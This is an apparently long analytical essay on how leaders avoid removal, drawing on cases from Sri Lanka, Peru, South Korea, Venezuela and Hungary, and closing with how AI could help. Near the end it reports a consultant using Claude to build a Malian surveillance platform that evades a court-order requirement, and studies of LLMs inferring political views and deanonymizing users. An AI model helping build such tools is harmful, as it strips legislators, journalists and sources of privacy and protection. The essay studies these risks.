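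Nobody has removed Bukele because hardly anybody wants to, and much of his support comes from a real fall in gang violence. But his popularity doesn't show what would happen if he lost it. His party controls the Assembly that would have to accuse him, and that Assembly chose the judges and the prosecutor who would handle the case. So he is entrenched, whatever his approval rating. It is harder to say whether he is also an autocrat, because while a leader keeps winning, nobody can observe whether they would accept defeat. The next presidential election is due in 2027, under rules his party wrote.

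So far, Donald Trump doesn't meet the test for entrenchment. Carrier and Carothers judged in August 2025 that he was concentrating power faster than most of the leaders they compared, but without the deep institutional changes found in many of the other countries. The trend is less reassuring inside the executive branch. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, an interview with Gultasli, the law professor Aziz Huq pointed to the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, which lets a president dismiss almost any executive official. Huq said that prosecutors who can be dismissed this way have come under immense pressure to bring cases against the president's opponents.

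### Disabling legislatures, courts and recalls

Replacing judges, as El Salvador's Assembly did in 2021, requires a legislative majority. A leader who is losing that majority can turn to party discipline instead.

In August 1991, opposition members of Sri Lanka's parliament and rebels in the governing United National Party secretly collected signatures for a notice to remove President Ranasinghe Premadasa. They had reason for secrecy, since the notice accused Premadasa of tapping his own ministers' telephones. The opposition claimed that 120 of the 225 members had signed. The Supreme Court's judgment in *Gamini Dissanayake v. M. C. M. Kaleel and Others* (1993), published in the Sri Lanka Law Reports, describes what happened next.

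- On 28 August, the Speaker's letter accepting the notice reached Premadasa during a cabinet meeting. All the ministers present raised their hands in support of the president, including two who were backing the notice.
- On 30 August, Premadasa suspended Parliament until 24 September.
- On 3 September, 116 members of the governing group told the Speaker in writing that they did not support the notice. Those who had signed it withdrew, claiming a mistake or misrepresentation.
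- On 6 September, the party expelled eight rebels.
- On 8 October, the Speaker ruled that the notice lacked enough valid signatures.
- On 3 December, the Supreme Court upheld the expulsions, which cost the eight their seats.

Expelling some of the dissidents was enough for the party. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sri Lanka's President Is Unsettled by Impeachment Effort* counted 47 self-declared dissidents, so 39 kept their places after seeing what could happen to them. Lalith Athulathmudali, one of the two ministers, told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that "absolutely" no democratic checks remained. Parliament never voted on removing Premadasa, who was killed by a suicide bomber in May 1993.

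Closing the legislature is quicker, but it requires soldiers. Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament by decree on 21 September 1993, although the constitution gave him no power to do so. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, and the deputies voted to remove him and swore in the vice president, Alexander Rutskoi, as acting president. The removal failed because the army obeyed Yeltsin and shelled the parliament building with tanks on 4 October.

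Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament on 25 July 2021 under an emergency clause of the constitution, and troops kept deputies out of the building. The constitution provided for removing a president, but the last step was a ruling by a Constitutional Court that did not exist. The parties, including Saied's opponents, had failed for years to agree on its judges. When deputies met online in March 2022 and voted to cancel his emergency measures, Saied dissolved parliament.

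Voters decide a recall, so a leader who has lost the legislature may still need to block it. Opponents of Nicolás Maduro won control of Venezuela's National Assembly in December 2015 and began a recall the next year, but Maduro's allies ran the electoral council and the courts. The council demanded a preliminary round of signatures from 1 per cent of voters, a step not in the constitution, and spent months checking them. On 20 October 2016, days before the opposition was due to collect signatures from the required 20 per cent, courts in several states annulled the preliminary round for alleged fraud, and the council suspended the recall. Delay alone would have protected the government, because from January 2017 a successful recall would have passed the presidency to Maduro's vice president instead of triggering an election.

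### Evading term limits

A leader who can't be removed early may still have to leave when the last permitted term runs out. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 cases in 106 countries, from 2000 onwards, in which a president reached that point. They counted 60 attempts to get round the limit, none of which simply ignored the constitution.

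| Main method | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60 per cent |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | Five |
| Install a successor whom the old president controls | 6 | Two |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | All |
| Delay the election | 3 | All |

In 46 of the 60 cases, the leader who made the attempt had come to power democratically. The list also includes a few attempts to benefit a past or future president rather than the one in office.

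About a third of presidents' attempts to stay beyond their term limits failed. Only one court stopped an attempt, when Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop one and failed. In 30 per cent of the successful cases, judges helped the president to stay. Popular resistance defeated far more attempts, especially when the president tried to amend the constitution. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. Amendments are public and end in a vote, which gives opponents a date to organise around.

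A court's formal power to stop a leader means little once the leader has chosen the judges. For the public to resist instead, people have to find out what the leader is doing and expect others to join them. Peru's government in the 1990s worked hard to prevent both.

### Peru under Fujimori and Montesinos

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won Peru's presidency in 1990, when inflation was over 7,000 per cent a year and the state was at war with the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. He gave control of the intelligence service, known as the SIN, to Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army officer who had been discharged on charges of selling secrets to the United States and had then worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. We know an unusual amount about Montesinos's methods because he demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed himself paying them.

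Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution in April 1992. This self-coup was popular, because many Peruvians blamed the old parties for the country's chaos, and voters re-elected him in 1995. The self-coup also gave him control of the courts. By 1997, 73 per cent of Peru's judges held provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them. When three judges of the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that year that Fujimori could not run for a third term, Congress dismissed them.

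Montesinos relied on knowing what everyone was doing. According to McMillan and Zoido, he tapped the telephones of allies as well as enemies. Twenty-five screens on his office wall showed live video from hidden cameras in places including the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. SIN agents also filmed visitors to a brothel, which gave him material for blackmail.

Montesinos used bribes to build a majority in Congress that would protect Fujimori. In the 2000 election, Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change sides, two more than he needed, so that no single member could threaten the majority by leaving. He paid five others to stay in their own parties as informants. Each defector signed a receipt, an application to join Fujimori's party and a written promise of loyalty. Courts would not have enforced these agreements,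 so Montesinos usually paid by the month, and anyone who broke the deal lost the remaining instalments. He also had films that incriminated the people who took the money.

Control of one institution helped Montesinos capture the next. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of the television station Channel 2, said he had turned down US$19 million for control of its news. In 1997, after the station broadcast reports on the SIN and on Montesinos's unexplained income, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control of the station to minority shareholders who supported the government. Television channels that had been bought then weakened the opposition. Montesinos remarked that a rival presidential candidate's press conference "never existed" after the big channels ignored it.

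By 2000, Montesinos's appointees also held all 17 top military posts, so he could influence every condition of removal. He could use television to suppress exposure and prop up public support, buy legislators and judges to prevent a decision, and expect the army's commanders to comply with him.

### What the bribe prices show

McMillan and Zoido used the receipts, films and later testimony to compare what Montesinos paid for each kind of protection between 1998 and 2000.

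| Who took the bribes | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | US$5,000 to US$20,000 | Under US$300,000 | 10 of 69 |
| Judges | US$5,000 to US$10,000 for senior judges | About US$250,000 | On the Supreme Court, 3 of 5 |
| Television channels | US$500,000 to US$1.5 million for the largest | Over US$3 million | Every widely watched channel |

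The bribe paid to the largest channel was five times the total paid to all the opposition legislators. McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the check the regime feared most. They consider the simpler explanation that television owners required larger bribes because they were richer than judges, but most of the channels were deep in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe.

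The last column gives a better explanation. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress or on a court, so he could pay whichever legislators or judges asked for the least. But he needed all the main television channels, because any one of them could broadcast a damaging story alone. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of what silence was worth to Montesinos. The prices partly measure this bargaining power, so they can't be read as a simple ranking of his fears.

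These prices also come from late in Fujimori's regime. He had already closed one Congress and made most judges easy to dismiss, which must have lowered the price of both legislators and judges. A new leader facing a confident legislature and secure judges might find very different prices. The figure for judges is also a rough estimate because many of the records are missing.

Even so, good evidence besides the prices suggests that Montesinos worried most about television. He met executives every day to plan the evening news, and he dismissed the independent newspapers as too small to matter. McMillan and Zoido explain this by arguing that citizens will risk acting against a government only if they expect many others to act too. Unlike a newspaper, a national broadcast lets viewers know that many others have seen the same thing.

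### The video that broke the system

On 14 September 2000, opposition politicians released a film of Montesinos paying US$15,000 to Alberto Kouri, one of the legislators who had changed sides. Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's bookkeeper and mistress, had taken the film from his office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down. But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the film over and over. Activists set up large screens in the streets so that people without cable could watch. The bribed channels then began to show the film too.

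Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax in November. Congress, which the opposition now led, rejected the resignation and removed him for moral incapacity by 62 votes to 9. By then he had lost his intelligence chief and his television channels and had given up trying to stay in office, so the removal procedure contributed very little to his fall.

Public exposure alone was not enough to remove Ukraine's President Leonid Kuchma. In 2000, an opposition politician released recordings that a bodyguard had secretly made in Kuchma's office. On them, Kuchma could be heard ordering officials to harass opponents and discussing how to get rid of Georgy Gongadze, a journalist whose headless body had turned up in a forest. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office until early 2005.

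McMillan and Zoido suggest several reasons why Fujimori fell after the secret recordings came out and Kuchma did not. Peru's economy was weak, and Fujimori's blatantly rigged re-election a few months earlier had already brought people into the streets. The Peruvian evidence was also on video, so Montesinos could not cast doubt on it with counter-accusations as he had with newspaper stories. It is impossible to tell from two cases which of these mattered most. Control of television and the newspapers may also have helped Kuchma, since Ukrainians had to find the transcripts on the internet.

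### Leaving office by other routes

Hungary shows that an entrenched leader can lose an election even when the opposition cannot remove him through parliament. As in Germany, parliament could have dismissed Viktor Orbán by a simple majority if it elected a successor at the same time. The opposition could not use this rule because Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally held 135 of the 199 seats after the 2022 election, and they had held a two-thirds majority for most of the period since 2010.

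ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), written with other European observers, found that parties did not compete on equal terms in Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. It lists biased public television, misuse of state resources, constituencies redrawn without an independent body, and an election commission dominated by members chosen by the governing parties. But candidates could campaign freely, and observers rated almost every vote count they watched as sound. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) reports that the opposition party Tisza won 53.2 per cent of the vote and 141 seats, and Fidesz won 38.6 per cent and 52 seats.

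Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years. He broke with it in 2024, when a scandal over a presidential pardon brought down the president and the justice minister, so the election also reflected a split within the ruling elite. Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that Magyar knew how the electoral system worked. Orbán had designed it to give a large bonus of seats to whichever party swept the countryside, assuming that would always be Fidesz. Magyar spent most of two years touring villages, sometimes six or eight in a day, and his party won the bonus.

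Orbán's government tried some of Montesinos's methods on Magyar. According to Scheppele, the security services infiltrated his campaign, and a woman working for Fidesz became his girlfriend and recorded their conversations. Shortly before the vote, someone published a photograph of a hotel bed and hinted that more would follow. Magyar's supporters responded by flooding the internet with AI-made pictures of Orbán in bed with foreign leaders. No tape appeared, and Scheppele thinks that by then nobody could have told a real one from a fake. That doubt helped Magyar, but it could also help a leader facing real evidence, since Montesinos would presumably call the Kouri film a deepfake if it came out today.

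An election can replace a removal procedure only if officials count the votes honestly and the loser leaves office. Orbán conceded unexpectedly early, though many Hungarians had feared a state of emergency (Laczó 2026). After Venezuela's election of July 2024, the opposition published tally sheets from most of the country's voting machines showing that Maduro had lost heavily. The electoral council still declared him the winner, and he stayed in power until American forces seized him in Caracas on 3 January 2026.

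Poland is a milder case than Hungary. European Pravda's *What led Orbán to the defeat and why autocracies are fragile* (2026) pairs Hungary with the 2023 defeat of Poland's Law and Justice party. But Law and Justice never held enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone, so it was less protected.

Mass protest has forced out other leaders. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024, after 15 years in power, when the army refused to keep defending her against a student-led uprising. In Madagascar in October 2025, young people protesting over water and power cuts won the support of an army unit, and President Andry Rajoelina left the country. While in hiding, he tried to dissolve the National Assembly, but the deputies voted to impeach him, and a colonel took power the same day. As in Peru, the legal removal came after the leader had already lost control, but this time it did not decide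 who governed next.

These cases are weak evidence of how often entrenched leaders fall, because they leave out leaders who are still in office. But they suggest that elections, protests, elite splits and leaks tend to work together. A disloyal insider leaked the Kouri film, and Magyar needed both a scandal and an election.

A new government may also find the old methods useful. Magyar's majority limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which ruled out Orbán's return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hungarian parliament rules out Orban return with 8-year limit for PMs* (2026). In July it removed the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's majority had chosen. It did so by amending the constitution, according to CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). A party with two-thirds of the seats had removed a head of state by changing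 the rules. Supporters could call this repairing a captured state, but a future Orbán could cite it as a precedent.

### What AI would have to add

None of these leaders needed advanced AI to escape removal. Premadasa used party rules, Maduro used judges and delay, and Montesinos used cash, cameras and telephone taps. So a removal procedure that fails under a leader with AI may fail for reasons that predate AI. AI matters only to the extent that it makes capturing the bodies responsible for removal easier, cheaper or harder to reverse.

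The weaknesses of Montesinos's system in Peru are on record, and they help show what AI might have changed. He dealt with more than 1,600 people, any of whom might have talked. He and his agents monitored the news themselves, and he misjudged Channel N, a small cable channel. His bookkeeper had access to the films. With AI to listen to the calls, watch the broadcasts and keep the records, he could have relied on fewer people. But AI would not have given him control of Channel N, whose owners seem to have valued their reputation more than his money.

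## When officials and soldiers refuse a leader's orders

After Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992, its members met in secret, declared the presidency vacant and swore in the vice president, Máximo San Román. The removal had no effect because the army, the police and the ministries kept taking orders from Fujimori.

Peru's Congress lacked compliance, the last of the four conditions of removal. Compliance depends on the people who hold the keys, run the payroll and carry the weapons, and nearly all of them were working for the leader the day before a removal.

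### Why leaders depend on cooperation

In a 1741 essay, the philosopher David Hume asked how a few people manage to govern so many. He reasoned that the governed always have more force, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards through what they believed.

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp based a theory of resistance on the idea that a ruler's power depends on what other people supply, such as their skills, their labour and their willingness to punish the disobedient. If enough people withdraw these, the ruler loses power. The peace researcher Johan Galtung objected that a ruler may not need the people who are resisting. A government funded by oil and protected by a well-paid guard can survive a strike by everyone else. Whether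 refusal works therefore depends less on how many people refuse than on whether the leader can manage without them.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem to explain why soldiers so often act together. Most officers want above all to avoid a fight inside the army and not to end up on the losing side, so each tries to do what the others will do. Plotters seize a broadcasting station early because announcing that a coup has succeeded can make it succeed. A president who attempts a self-coup starts with an advantage because officers normally expect one another to obey the president.

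Expectations about what others will do can't explain why the first person refuses, though, because that person acts before anyone knows which way the rest will go. The first person must have some other reason, such as a conviction or a rule of the job. Singh's closest evidence also comes from Ghana, where soldiers were trying to overthrow governments rather than deciding whether to serve one.

### South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024

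President Yoon Suk Yeol's opponents controlled the National Assembly. They had brought 22 impeachment motions against officials during his term and were cutting his budget. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law, and a decree soon afterwards banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. To keep his decree in force, Yoon had to prevent a majority, 151 of the 300 members, from meeting and voting to lift it.

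Yoon needed his ministers first, so he called 11 of them to his office shortly before he went on television. Several later testified that he simply informed them of his decision, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict, confirms that no real deliberation took place and that Yoon never obtained the ministers' signatures. Nobody in the room stopped him. A judge later found that the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, had taken part believing the attempt might succeed, Newsday reported. Singh would expect an official to reason this way. The interior minister, Lee Sang-min, relayed orders to cut off electricity and water to media outlets critical of Yoon, according to the court findings reported in JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to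 prison*, but no outlet lost its supply.

The police did much of what Yoon wanted. Yoon called the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times. Officers sealed the Assembly grounds, let members and staff through for about half an hour, and then shut the gates completely. Some members climbed over the wall and others never got in. Yet Cho did not arrest legislators or trace the people on a list he had received, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), which names the officers who resisted that night.

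The army's most useful refusal came from Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the restricted airspace over Seoul. At 22:46, 19 minutes after the declaration, he turned down a request to let special forces helicopters through. He refused three times in all, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, and army headquarters eventually overruled him. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have. When Kim first refused, he could not have known what the rest of the army would do, and he seems to have been applying the ordinary rules of his job.

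Soldiers then broke windows and entered the main building, where legislators' aides physically resisted them. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told the special warfare commander, Kwak Jong-keun, and others to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, since there did not yet seem to be a quorum. Kwak had testified to this. JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) records Yoon's denial. The Korea Times (2025) reported a different explanation from the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, who said he had told commanders to remove the "yowon" (commandos) and they had heard "euiwon" (lawmakers). The commanders did not clear the chamber. According to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law* (2024), their refusal allowed the legislators to stay and vote.

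Elsewhere, people obeyed some orders and not others:

- Hong Jang-won, deputy chief of the intelligence service, received a call from Yoon asking him to help the military's counterintelligence command. That command was trying to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders. Hong did not help.
- All seven lawyers in the counterintelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Troops still entered the commission, took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems.
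- The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops. Other corps did.

At 01:02, 190 legislators, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to lift martial law (Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th*), and soldiers began to withdraw. Yoon may not have accepted the result at once. An officer who overheard his calls to the capital's defence commander testified that Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying to get in and said he could declare martial law two or three more times (Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*). The cabinet met before dawn and lifted the decree about six hours after Yoon announced it.

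### Refusing, stalling and obeying

The Constitutional Court later said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police were "passive" in carrying out their duties. The court added that this did not make Yoon's conduct any less serious.

The evidence suggests passivity more than defiance. Colonel Cho Seong-hyun of the Capital Defence Command became famous for telling his troops to wait at Seogang Bridge instead of crossing the river to the Assembly, and the defence ministry gave him a medal for refusing illegal orders. But Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports evidence that he first told them to take their batons, go in and remove people. He countermanded that order around 1 a.m., minutes before or after the vote. One special prosecutor treated his conduct as passive or as a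 refusal and declined to charge him. In August 2026 a second charged him with taking part in the insurrection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. His lawyers say he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately held the troops back to avoid a clash.

Officers facing prosecution have a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, but the Constitutional Court accepted the disputed testimony of Kwak and Hong Jang-won as fact, and the helicopter delay doesn't depend on anyone's account of their motives. Reluctance was only one reason the attempt failed, though. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the court that tried Yoon for insurrection found that his plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to avoid live ammunition and direct force. A better-prepared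 president willing to use lethal force might have got further with the same soldiers.

### From impeachment to removal

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party stayed away. CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment* records that the Assembly impeached him a week later by 204 votes to 85, with 12 members of his party in favour. Yoon lost his powers that evening, and Han Duck-soo became acting president.

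Han then showed that an official can also protect a leader by refusing to act. He declined to appoint the three justices the Assembly had chosen to fill the Constitutional Court's empty seats. Removal takes six votes, and only six of the court's nine seats were filled, so a single dissent would have returned Yoon to power. The Assembly impeached Han too, on 27 December, and his replacement, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three.

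Yoon's bodyguards also resisted his detention. A court had issued a warrant, but when investigators arrived at his residence on 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers blocked them. The investigators left after more than five hours. Choi, by then acting president, did not order the guards to give way. Over the next twelve days, the head of the presidential security service resigned, and investigators warned the guards that obstructing the warrant could cost them their jobs and pensions. When a much larger police force arrived on 15 January, most of the guards stayed out of sight, and Yoon gave himself up.

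In that standoff, a couple of hundred guards blocked a valid warrant for twelve days, even though Yoon had already lost his powers. This shows how few people a leader needs to hold one building. The standoff did not decide whether Yoon would be removed, since the court could try him whether or not he was in custody.

The Constitutional Court held 11 hearings and heard 16 witnesses, including the defence minister and the police chief, according to the judge Eungi Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. On 4 April 2025, all eight justices voted to remove Yoon. The presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes later, according to ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. Asia Times reported that his party accepted the ruling and apologised to the public. Compliance was easier by then because Yoon had been without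 presidential powers for 111 days.

Acceptance has weakened since then. After Yoon's criminal conviction in February 2026, his party's leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, refused to cut ties with him and endorsed his reasons for declaring martial law. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) treats that refusal as a threat to the courts' authority.

### The criminal cases

The Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. It found that he did so by sending troops to stop the Assembly from working. It did not treat the declaration of martial law as a crime in itself, because doing so might deter a president from using the army in a real emergency. On appeal, prosecutors have again asked for a death sentence, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial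 law* (2026). The appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

| Defendant | Post in December 2024 | Main charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Leading an insurrection | Life; appeal pending |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Using guards to resist arrest, bypassing ministers, falsifying the proclamation | 7 years; final |
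| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law | 23 years on appeal, down from 30 |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | Insurrection | 30 years; appeal pending |
| Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | Insurrection | 15 years on appeal, down from 23 |
| Lee Sang-min | Interior minister | Insurrection | 7 years at first instance |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | Insurrection | 12 years; appeal pending |
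| Yeo In-hyung | Counterintelligence commander | Insurrection | 18 years at first instance |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital defence commander | Insurrection | 15 years at first instance |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Special warfare commander | Insurrection | 9 years at first instance |
| Kim Hyun-tae | Head of the 707th special forces unit | Insurrection | 12 years at first instance |

The most recent judgment came on 4 December, in the drone case. The appeals court read the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the lower court had, but still called the operation "highly reprehensible" (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)). An appeals court reduced Han's sentence in May (The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts ex-PM's sentence to 15 years* (2026)). The generals were sentenced in September (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get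 severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026)) and Kim Hyun-tae in August (Seoul Shinmun's *'내란 가담' 군 전직 간부에 중형* (2026)). Yoon has won one case, in November, when the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal on a charge of lying about his plans for the cabinet meeting (The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026)).

These punishments give future officers mixed incentives. Kwak did not clear the chamber, and his testimony helped remove Yoon, but he had sent troops to the Assembly and was sentenced to nine years. The police chief declined to make arrests but sealed the gates. AM 590 The Answer's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* reports that the court removed him for carrying out orders he clearly knew to be unlawful. An officer who studies these cases has good reason to refuse at the start,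 but one who has already obeyed the first order may see less to gain from disobeying the second.

In October 2026 a court acquitted former soldiers over a planning meeting at a fast-food restaurant, because they had carried out orders without knowing the details (Seoul Shinmun's *내란죄 '국헌문란' 엄격히 따지는 법원* (2026)). The ruling is fair to the soldiers, but it gives no one a reason to ask, as the colonel in charge of the airspace did, what an order is for.

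American officers would face at least as much uncertainty. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer examines domestic orders that look lawful but that a general believes would violate constitutional rights. Existing law gives the general little guidance, so Maurer proposes a statute to protect some refusals. But generals who overrule an elected president weaken civilian control of the military, even when they mean to save the constitution, and an army that feels free to judge a president's orders may later refuse good ones.

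### Peru in 1992 and 2022

Peru has had two self-coups, and the security forces obeyed only the first.

On 7 December 2022, Peru's Congress was due to hold its third debate on removing President Pedro Castillo, and it was doubtful that his opponents had the 87 votes they needed. Shortly before noon he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew and reorganising the courts. Ministers resigned within the hour. The police chief later testified that Castillo had ordered him by telephone to close Congress and arrest the attorney general, and that he had not complied. The armed forces and police then issued a joint statement refusing to support any breach of the constitution. Congress removed Castillo with 101 votes that afternoon, and police officers detained him on his way to the Mexican embassy. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison.

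Fujimori planned his self-coup with military leaders. On the night of 5 April 1992, troops and armoured vehicles surrounded Congress and the courts, and the commanders publicly declared their support. Polls soon found that about four in five Peruvians approved. When General Jaime Salinas Sedó tried to overthrow Fujimori that November and restore constitutional government, too few officers joined him, the plot leaked, and he went to prison.

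Fujimori had both popularity and preparation, and Castillo had neither, so these two cases can't separate the effects of each. But they fit Singh's account quite well. In each case, every officer learned from the commanders' public statement what the others would do, and the losing side collapsed quickly.

Security forces that reject an unlawful president may still obey terrible orders from a lawful one. In the months after Castillo's fall, Peruvian soldiers and police killed about 50 protesters and bystanders during demonstrations against his successor, Dina Boluarte. His fall therefore doesn't prove that Peru's forces had become reliably committed to democratic rights.

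### Thought experiment: Seoul without hesitation

Suppose that every order Yoon gave or approved on 3 December 2024 had gone to machines that carried it out immediately and without question. In this thought experiment, the machines can fly, guard a gate and carry a struggling adult out of a building, and everything else about the night stays the same.

If machines had been carrying out the orders, the vote to lift martial law would have been in serious danger. It needed 151 members and 190 took part, so keeping out 40 of them would have blocked it. Any one of three changes might have been enough. Without Kim Moon-sang's refusals, the special forces would have arrived at around 23:00, two hours before the vote. Fewer members would have reached the chamber if police had not let people through the gates for half an hour. And machines ordered to drag out whoever was inside would have tried to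 do it.

Colonel Cho's order to halt at the bridge probably mattered less, because he gave it at about 1 a.m., when the Assembly was about to vote. His troops would have mattered only if Yoon had pressed on after the vote. Seizing the election commission's servers would not have stopped the vote either, though Yoon might have used them to support his claims of election fraud.

Other steps did not depend on soldiers or police hesitating. Legislators and citizens went to the Assembly knowing that troops were on the way, and some members would presumably have climbed the walls whoever was guarding them. Ministers would still have had to decide whether to lift the decree, and eight judges would still have had to decide whether to remove Yoon. There is no evidence in the record that obedient machines would have changed any of their minds.

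But the later decisions might never have arisen without people's reluctance to carry out Yoon's orders during the first two and a half hours. If the Assembly had not voted to demand an end to martial law, the cabinet would have had no constitutional duty to lift it. If the speaker and the party leaders on the arrest list had been in custody, the Assembly could hardly have impeached Yoon eleven days later, and without an impeachment the Constitutional Court would have had no case.

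The court might also have had less evidence if Yoon had given his orders to AI systems. It learned what he had ordered largely from the people he had telephoned. With AI systems, it would have needed their logs, which a president who controlled the systems might also control. According to the Oman Observer, prosecutors in the case that ended in his seven-year sentence accused Yoon of telling a commander to delete records from secure military phones.

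If machines had guarded Yoon's residence in January, the outcome would have depended on whom they were programmed to obey. The police would have had to fight their way past machines that obeyed Yoon personally, since these would have had no pensions to lose. Machines programmed to honour a court's warrant would have let the investigators through on 3 January, twelve days before the human guards stood aside.

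## AI surveillance of legislators, judges, journalists and protesters

Surveillance could protect a leader earlier than obedient machines could, by stopping a removal before it reached a vote. The machines would matter only after the leader had given an order.

### What AI adds to older surveillance

Governments have long been able to collect more information than they could analyse. Somebody had to listen to each tapped call and decide what mattered, and even Montesinos needed agents to do it. AI can now do much of that work. Software transcribes an hour of speech for well under a dollar, and a language model can search or summarise the transcripts. Face recognition identifies people in crowd footage that nobody would have had time to watch. Other software links a person's records across databases that different agencies built for different purposes.

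Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant who used the company's AI model, Claude, to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, apparently alone. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It recognises people by voice when they switch SIM cards, infers secret meetings and writes a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that rule. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this didn't shut down the platform because it runs on other AI models on local computers.

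The same report describes a Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups. It once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says AI is making state surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target. Lower costs could still matter a great deal for removal, because a government that once watched a few party leaders could afford to watch every legislator, along with their aides and families, and fewer people would know about it.

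Anthropic sees only what people do with its own product, and it chose these cases because they were unusual. Most come from countries that are not democracies. Much less is public about democratic governments. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies can "likely" use AI to map relationships and predict people's movements. The campaign group could not be more certain because the agencies disclose so little. Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules.

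AI can also rank people by how likely they are to be disloyal. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote online about subjects other than politics. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.80 on Reddit users and 0.69 on users of a debating site, where random guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. But a leader facing removal needs to know who within the governing party might break away, which is harder to infer than party affiliation.

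Errors matter more when a government is searching a large group for a few people. Suppose five of its 10,000 officials are leaking to the press, and software flags 80 per cent of leakers but also 20 per cent of everyone else. It would flag four leakers and about 2,000 innocent people. The same error rate would hardly matter for 45 legislators from the governing party, because the leader could watch all of them.

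### Deterring sources

A removal often starts when someone inside the government discloses what they know. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can identify anonymous writers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web access identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly declined to guess. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

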